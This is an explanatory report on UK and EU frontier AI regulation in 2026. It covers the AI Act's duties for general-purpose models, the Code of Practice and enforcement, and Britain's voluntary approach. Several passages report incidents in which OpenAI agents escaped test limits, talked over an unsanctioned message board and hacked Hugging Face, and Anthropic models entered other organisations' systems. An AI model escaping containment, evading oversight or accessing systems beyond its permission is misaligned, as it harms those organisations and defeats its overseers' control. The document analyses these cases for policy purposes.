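# The future of British and EU frontier AI regulation after 2026

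## Where Britain and the EU stand at the end of 2026

Frontier AI regulation consists of the legal duties, state powers and public institutions that governments use to try to control the risks of the most capable AI models. The European Union regulates these models through the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against their developers since 2 August 2026. Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models with their developers' agreement, and the government promised legislation in 2024.

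On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new cabinet committee, a cyber security bill and a plan to use Britain's coming year as G20 chair to reach a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It did not include a law on frontier developers.

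### What frontier AI is, and why governments treat it separately

The term "frontier AI" came into official use in 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published before a summit on AI safety that November, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most ...". Its main examples were the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under this definition, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because better models overtake it.

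A rival definition had appeared a few months earlier. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, traces it to a paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. They reserved the term for models with possible "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert design a biochemical weapon or mounting cyberattacks. The British wording covers the best models whether or not anyone has shown them to be dangerous, whereas a law using the researchers' wording would require somebody to judge a model's danger before knowing whether the rules applied. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but British policy has kept the relative sense, in which frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given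 time.

Safety law usually starts from a product's purpose, which makes it hard to apply to an AI model with many uses. An inspector can ask whether a lift, or a program that reads X-rays, is safe for the job its maker sells it to do. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, distinguishes such task-specific systems from those built on general models, which can do many different jobs and be built into other companies' products. A hospital, a bank and a fraudster may all use the same model, but a hospital regulator will see only the hospital's use of it. The committee also found that large developers pass legal liability on to the firms that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot faults. A duty on the model itself would apply to the developer, which can repair it.

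The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a research paper and not government policy, expected the most capable models to come from the few firms with enough resources to build them. That should make supervision easier, since a regulator could identify every firm. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China and describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. The EU deals with this by applying its duties to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they are based. Britain could draft a similar law, though its smaller market would give it less leverage. Both approaches work less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and no one can reliably recall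 them.

An incident in July 2026 added another reason. Several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the case in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Because the agents did the damage during testing, a law that applies only from the moment of sale would not have covered it.

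### Two routes from 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few practices and placing heavy duties on "high-risk systems", meaning AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well. During negotiations that continued past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU's legislators added a separate tier for them. This tier includes extra safety duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act became law in 2024, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties but left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

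In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply common principles in their own fields. Unlike the EU, it proposed no new statute. Three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights judged the result patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

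The Sunak government asked frontier developers to cooperate voluntarily. It encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The same year it set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Labour won the July 2024 election and within weeks promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It praised AISI's expertise but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the state and a company disagree about its safety.

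The legal difference between Britain and the EU is more recent than this history suggests. The AI Act's rules for models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. At the end of 2026, EU authorities have had more power than British ones to compel frontier developers to act for only about four months.

### Duties, conduct and language

British and EU policy can converge or diverge in the duties that an authority can enforce, in what developers do, and in how officials talk about risk. A claim that Britain is "moving towards Europe" may be true of one and false of the others. **Legal alignment** means that British and EU law place similar enforceable duties on frontier developers. **Alignment in practice** means that developers behave the same way in both places although the laws differ. **Lasting divergence** is a difference in enforceable duties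 that survives changes of government and outside pressure. Shared language about risk is weaker than either kind of alignment, and officials can adopt it long before the law changes.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, sets deadlines for these reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. They must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that.

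Burnham asks for something that sounds similar. Under one of his guardrails, developers would be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents". The prime minister presents this as part of a principle of transparency towards governments and the public, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who put the question to him, chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Twelve days earlier, the committee had listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards, and Burnham's speech did not make reporting mandatory.

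The government's own plans come close to such a duty but do not extend it to developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These are the organisations that an attack hits, so a developer whose model carried out the attack would not have to report it under the bill unless it also ran one of those services. Ministers set out further plans in October. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that these plans put no obligation on AI developers. Ministers were only considering incident reporting, and it might cover only operators of essential services.

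Companies could bring British and EU practice closer together even if British law does not change. A company that has signed the EU code needs staff and procedures for reporting to the AI Office, and it could send the same reports to the British government with little extra work. If most developers did this, British officials would learn roughly what the AI Office learns. But the reporting would be voluntary in Britain, so any company could stop.

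Britain could close the legal gap by legislating. The Society for Computers & Law, in *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, summarises one plan for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The EU could also close the gap by repealing or reducing its duties on models, which would bring the two closer without any change in British law. Companies could make the gap matter less by applying one standard everywhere, because one safety process is cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European rules through company practice the "Brussels effect". Its reach is limited here because a developer can release a model in London and hold it back from Paris. It would also leave people in Britain relying on a law that their own parliament cannot amend. Anyone who forecasts "alignment" should therefore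 say which of these routes they expect, because a British bill would add protection while EU cuts would remove it.

### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Most of the evidence about what Britain will do next comes from statements that ministers can take back. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made three in under three weeks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had reported Narayan's remark that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Strictly read, the three statements are compatible, because none commits him to anything. A reader could still cite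 the third to predict a law, or the second to predict none.

A better guide is how much it would cost to reverse each thing. The order below runs from the most costly to the least.

| Kind of evidence | Example at the end of 2026 | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force, including adopted amendments | The AI Act; the Digital Omnibus | A new law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both accept |
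| Enforcement act | A formal request for information from the Commission to a developer | A decision by the Commission to drop the matter, in view of other developers |
| Spending and institutions | AISI and its budget | A later budget, and the loss of staff who are hard to replace |
| Bill before Parliament | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A government decision to drop it |
| Ministerial promise | Labour's promise of 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models | Delay, at some political cost |
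| Parliamentary proposal | The call for an AI Safety and Security Bill | A government reply that declines it |
| Speech | Burnham's four guardrails | Another speech |

Some of these rankings are debatable, especially the middle ones. Spending ranks above a bill because AISI has already survived a change of governing party. A Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it, and Byrne's transcript shows that Burnham credited Sunak with its creation in front of MPs. AISI's funding is less clear, because the additional £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office cites in the latest Budget also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

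The table lists commitments by London and Brussels, so it leaves out outside pressure. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His view does not bind Britain or the EU, but it may change what they are willing to do. Any effect would show up in their later laws, budgets and enforcement decisions.

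A fair objection to putting law at the top is that a statute can be very hard to repeal and still achieve little. Narayan made this point in his October speech. During the Industrial Revolution, he said, Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills, but they did little good until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. He concluded that institutions matter as well as laws, which is a reasonable defence of AISI. But an Act of Parliament gave the 1833 inspectors their powers, including the right to enter a mill against its owner's wishes. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no comparable right of entry. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August, and the value of the European law now depends a good deal on how the Office uses them.

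## What EU law requires of general-purpose AI models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter from the systems built with them. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a guide. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the usual minimum at 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. A model above that threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video.

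The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Act's basic duties therefore apply to many models far below the frontier, and only the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, amounts to a law on frontier AI.

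### Who counts as a provider

The duties apply to a model's provider, which is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Article 3(3) includes providers that give their models away, and the duties apply wherever the provider is based. An American developer becomes a provider when it first makes a model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. It must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

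Most businesses that use AI fall outside the definition. A bank that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further on its own data, becomes the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the bank would need a frontier-scale training run of more than 10^25 FLOP to qualify. Even then, the European Commission expects it to document only its own changes.

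The one-third rule keeps responsibility with the original developer, but it measures how much computation a change uses, not what the change does. Someone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with far less computation than the threshold and never become a provider.

The one-third rule and the 10^23 mark come from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

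### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. TNW reports that Commission guidance names four such risks: attacks with biological weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

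In the version the Commission publishes with the 2026 amendments, Article 51 places a model in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. A developer can calculate its training compute before training ends, but may not learn what the model can do until much later.

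Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary. It does this by a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. This makes the boundary of the upper tier easier to change than the duties within it, which only a new law can amend. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, models between the two figures would lose the presumption that places them in the upper tier.

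Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission says that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

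The Commission can also designate a model for the systemic-risk tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used. Designation matters for models below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through its reach or its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

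A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must keep an up-to-date public list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. First, the provider must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training data, energy consumption, training and testing process, and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Second, it must give companies that want to build the model into their own products documents that explain what the model can and cannot do, well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations under the Act.

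The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets copyright holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which AI training depends. Providers must find and respect these opt-outs, using up-to-date technology. The fourth duty is to publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. This summary is the only one of the four documents that the public is sure to see, since the authorities must keep the technical file confidential.

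Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents, as long as they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so a developer cannot avoid the safety duties by releasing a frontier model as open source.

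Those safety duties are in Article 55. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which copies the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, shows that they survived the Digital Omnibus. There are again four:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful, and the provider must document the results.
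- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, partly so that nobody steals the model.

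Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not state how much risk may remain. It also requires them to report incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. Much of the practical content of EU frontier AI law is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

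Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53. The first includes a standard form for the technical documentation, and the second sets out ways to meet the copyright duty. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with models in the upper tier. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

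Companies have the same legal obligations whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how they can prove compliance. A signatory can point to the Code's measures, while a company that has not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Companies that decline to sign also give up the legal certainty that signing provides, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

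The Code gives companies less legal certainty than a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53 and 55, a company that meets such a standard is formally presumed to comply. The articles attach no such presumption to the Code, and companies may rely on it only until a standard is available. A signatory that ignores the Code's measures can still be fined, though the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

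The AI Office also promised that during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code gave cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might take time.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, with no explanation for the lower number. The 21 included most of the best-known Western developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

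xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has accepted the Code's method for the frontier duties but has to make its own case on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. It argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong approach to AI, though Euronews noted that the Act binds Meta all the same. In the summer of 2026 Meta did accept a different European code, as De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported. That one concerns the labelling of AI-made content and has no bearing on Meta's duties as a developer of general-purpose models.

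Moonshot is also missing from the Commission's list. The Act allows other means of compliance, so absence from the list does not prove a breach. Absence also creates more work for the AI Office, which must examine each such company's own method instead of checking it against a common one.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers form a sequence, but the Commission does not always have to start at the first step. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before taking formal action. Companies that build on a model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, using the channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The scientific panel can send an alert under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

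**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one.

**Evaluations.** After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92 if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in an upper-tier model. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and require access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests) or other technical means, including source code.

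**Corrective measures.** Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which concerns representatives in the EU. The clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a provider that delayed an evaluation could also delay the safety measures. If a provider offers suitable commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

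**Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The same article lets the Commission require a provider to limit a model's availability, take it off the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is the strongest of the powers but is of little use against open-weight models.

**Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently refuses any of these requests. It can also fine a provider directly for breaking the Act's rules, including those in Article 55. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

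The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is therefore €300 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover.

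These fines are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine may matter less to a rich developer than a restriction on sales, which would also lose it European customers.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, another copy of the amended text, confirms that the duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, while fines and the Commission's other enforcement powers applied only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date the Digital Omnibus did not change. The extra time has little effect on frontier AI in the relative sense (the most capable models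 at a given time), because newer models have overtaken those of early 2025.

### Models that have not reached the market

It is unclear whether the duties apply to a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) excludes such models from the Act altogether. On this reading, a developer could train and test a dangerous model for months without any obligations under the Act.

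Other parts of the Act suggest that the safety duties start earlier. The two-week period for notification can begin as soon as a developer learns that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which may be well before training ends. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission seems to favour the earlier start too. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. When it rejects a provider's objection, it treats the safety duties as applying from the time the model crossed the threshold, which happens during training.

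The broader reading, that duties begin before release, seems more persuasive for a model that a company plans to sell in Europe, because testing for systemic risk is of little use if it starts after the public has access. But it depends on the Court interpreting the exclusion narrowly, and the Court has not ruled on the point. A developer could also argue that notification only prepares for duties that begin on release, and "development" in Article 55 might mean risks that a finished model carries because of how the developer built it.

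It is less clear when the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for a product or service that others receive, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that runs an unreleased model to operate its European chatbot would probably meet that test. A developer that uses the model only to design its successor could argue that it is doing research. In a 2024 explanation, the Commission said the exemption for internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk, citing recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

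TNW reported that two OpenAI models were involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, one of them Sol, the company's flagship. A provider cannot claim that a model already on sale in the EU is a prototype, even when the harm happens in a test. If the second model was unreleased, OpenAI could have made that claim about it, although both models were involved in the same attack.

The enforcement powers have a similar gap. Article 92 gives the Commission no separate power to evaluate models before release. It applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so Stan's claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can do this is correct only if an unreleased model already counts as such a model. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before release, and the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its place on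 the market. To stop a training run or the use of a model inside a company, the Commission would have to read its power to require mitigation broadly. A developer that kept a model out of Europe entirely would usually not be a provider there, even if people elsewhere used the model to harm Europeans.

### Whether the Commission will use its powers

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 give the Commission and the AI Office powers but do not oblige either to use them in a particular case. The Commission says it prefers technical dialogue with companies and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It has since sent requests for information, the mildest of those powers. The preference for dialogue could mean that problems get solved quietly, or that the Office is reluctant to confront large American companies, and the statute is consistent with both explanations.

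Staffing is another reason for doubt. TNW reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but officials still have to choose the cases, judge the evidence and defend decisions in court against companies with far larger legal teams.

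In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, even though Anthropic had signed the Code. The Office could not yet back its requests with fines. Now it can, but Article 92 lets the Commission set the deadline for access, and if that deadline is several months away, the model could no longer be at the frontier when it arrives.

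## EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any developer.

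### The August requests

The Commission learned of the best-known incidents before it had the power to demand information about them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up "more formally".

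Accounts of that follow-up differ on its date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first letters, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August. Mätzler is also better placed to know, since he is a lawyer writing as a representative of model providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

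It is unclear how many companies received which questions. Borak's spokesman mentioned more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and questions about safety, security and training. Mondaq describes two separate sets of requests and gives the figure of more than 30 only for the set on copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, those companies had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Mondaq gives no number for the companies that received the safety questions.

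The Commission has not named the recipients. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on the Ukrainian site Kurs, noted that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that some of the recipients were Chinese. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Most likely, more than 30 companies received requests of some kind, and a smaller group, including the leading developers, had to answer the safety questions.

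The AI Office's questions covered three subjects, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later described in speeches. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the first was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The other two were how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models once people are using them.

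The copyright questions attracted less attention but may be easier to enforce. The AI Office asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright law and to supply the missing summaries. Checking whether a company has published a summary requires less judgement than deciding whether its security is good enough. Sending formal requests to companies that had stayed out of the talks fits the Commission's stated policy of trying dialogue first.

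### Whether a "simple" request is binding

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU law often distinguishes between a simple request, which the recipient may decline to answer, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. If the August letters were simple requests in that sense, the AI Office had only asked for cooperation, as AISI does in Britain.

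The AI Act distinguishes between simple requests and decisions for AI systems, but not for models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can use either for the systems it supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model. A company doesn't have to reply to a simple request, but if it does, the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers.

Requests for information about models come under Article 91, which provides for only one kind of request. Under the amended text published by the European Commission, the provider "shall supply the information requested". A developer that ignores such a request therefore risks a fine under Article 101, regardless of how the letter is titled.

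On this reading, the August requests to model providers were binding. The word "simple" may have come from a template for other EU procedures, where it has its usual meaning. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen also told the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the powers took effect. A company could still challenge a particular question as unnecessary for assessing compliance.

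### The October meeting and the November questions

On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel, the 60 independent experts it had appointed in June. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists the subjects as loss of control over models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the panel about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models.

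Beyond the individual incidents, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews reporting. They feared that many incidents were going unreported and said that more capable models tend to drift further from the goals their designers set.

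On the day of the meeting, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of the two companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had sent requests, but Constantin noted that she did not name the companies.

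These reports probably revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the August requests, rather than a new round in October. Virkkunen listed the same three subjects in Dublin: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November she told Portuguese journalists about a general request in August and specific questions to the two companies on 6 November, and mentioned nothing in between. It is still possible that the companies received a separate letter in early October that she left out.

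The November questions were more pointed. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies, but she did not disclose their contents. She also confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But she said the reports did not give the Commission a full picture, and that it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

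One reason she gave was that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even if they have a duty to report them, so a regulator also needs them to monitor their agents properly. That may be why the August requests covered monitoring.

Virkkunen's admission does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. She said that other companies had also had incidents, and did not say which incidents had reached Brussels through the press. A developer might have missed an incident, judged it too minor to count as serious, or believed that the Act did not cover it because it happened in a test. A developer that noticed a serious incident covered by the Act and did not report it would be in breach. Burnham wants developers in Britain to report incidents quickly, but the European experience suggests that some will go unreported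 even with a legal duty.

### Whether the Act covers escapes from testing

"We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny. The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

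Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. Putting an agent into service would end the exemption for research and testing, but Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as doing so.

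The wording of the Act supports his objection. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied anything to anyone. The Commission's test is based on where the effects are felt, although the exemption depends on what the company has done with the model. The virus comparison explains why lawmakers might want to cover escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them.

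The Commission has a better argument about Sol, the OpenAI flagship involved in the Hugging Face attack, because that model was already on sale. OpenAI could reply that the agents were running in an experimental set-up that no customer could buy. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to the model itself, and a model that can break out of one set-up may be able to break out of another. If the Commission brings a case, it would be wise to base it on the marketed model and avoid the broader claim about effects.

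A harder case would be a model that its developer has never offered to anyone, but that escapes and damages a company in Germany. The Act would apply on the Commission's reading but not on Scannell's. If the model damaged only a company in Britain, even the Commission's test would probably not be met, because nothing would have happened on the EU market. To satisfy its own test, the Commission therefore needs an answer to the November question about which incidents happened in Europe.

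The Commission's statements also appear to conflict. According to Arab48, Virkkunen said in October that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, yet the unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce them during testing. Both can be true if developers have duties throughout and the Commission chooses to act only after a model escapes. But it would then be punishing a company for poor containment that it had declined to police beforehand. If the duties themselves begin only with the escape, the Commission could penalise a failure to report the escape or repair the damage, but perhaps not the weak security that allowed the model to escape.

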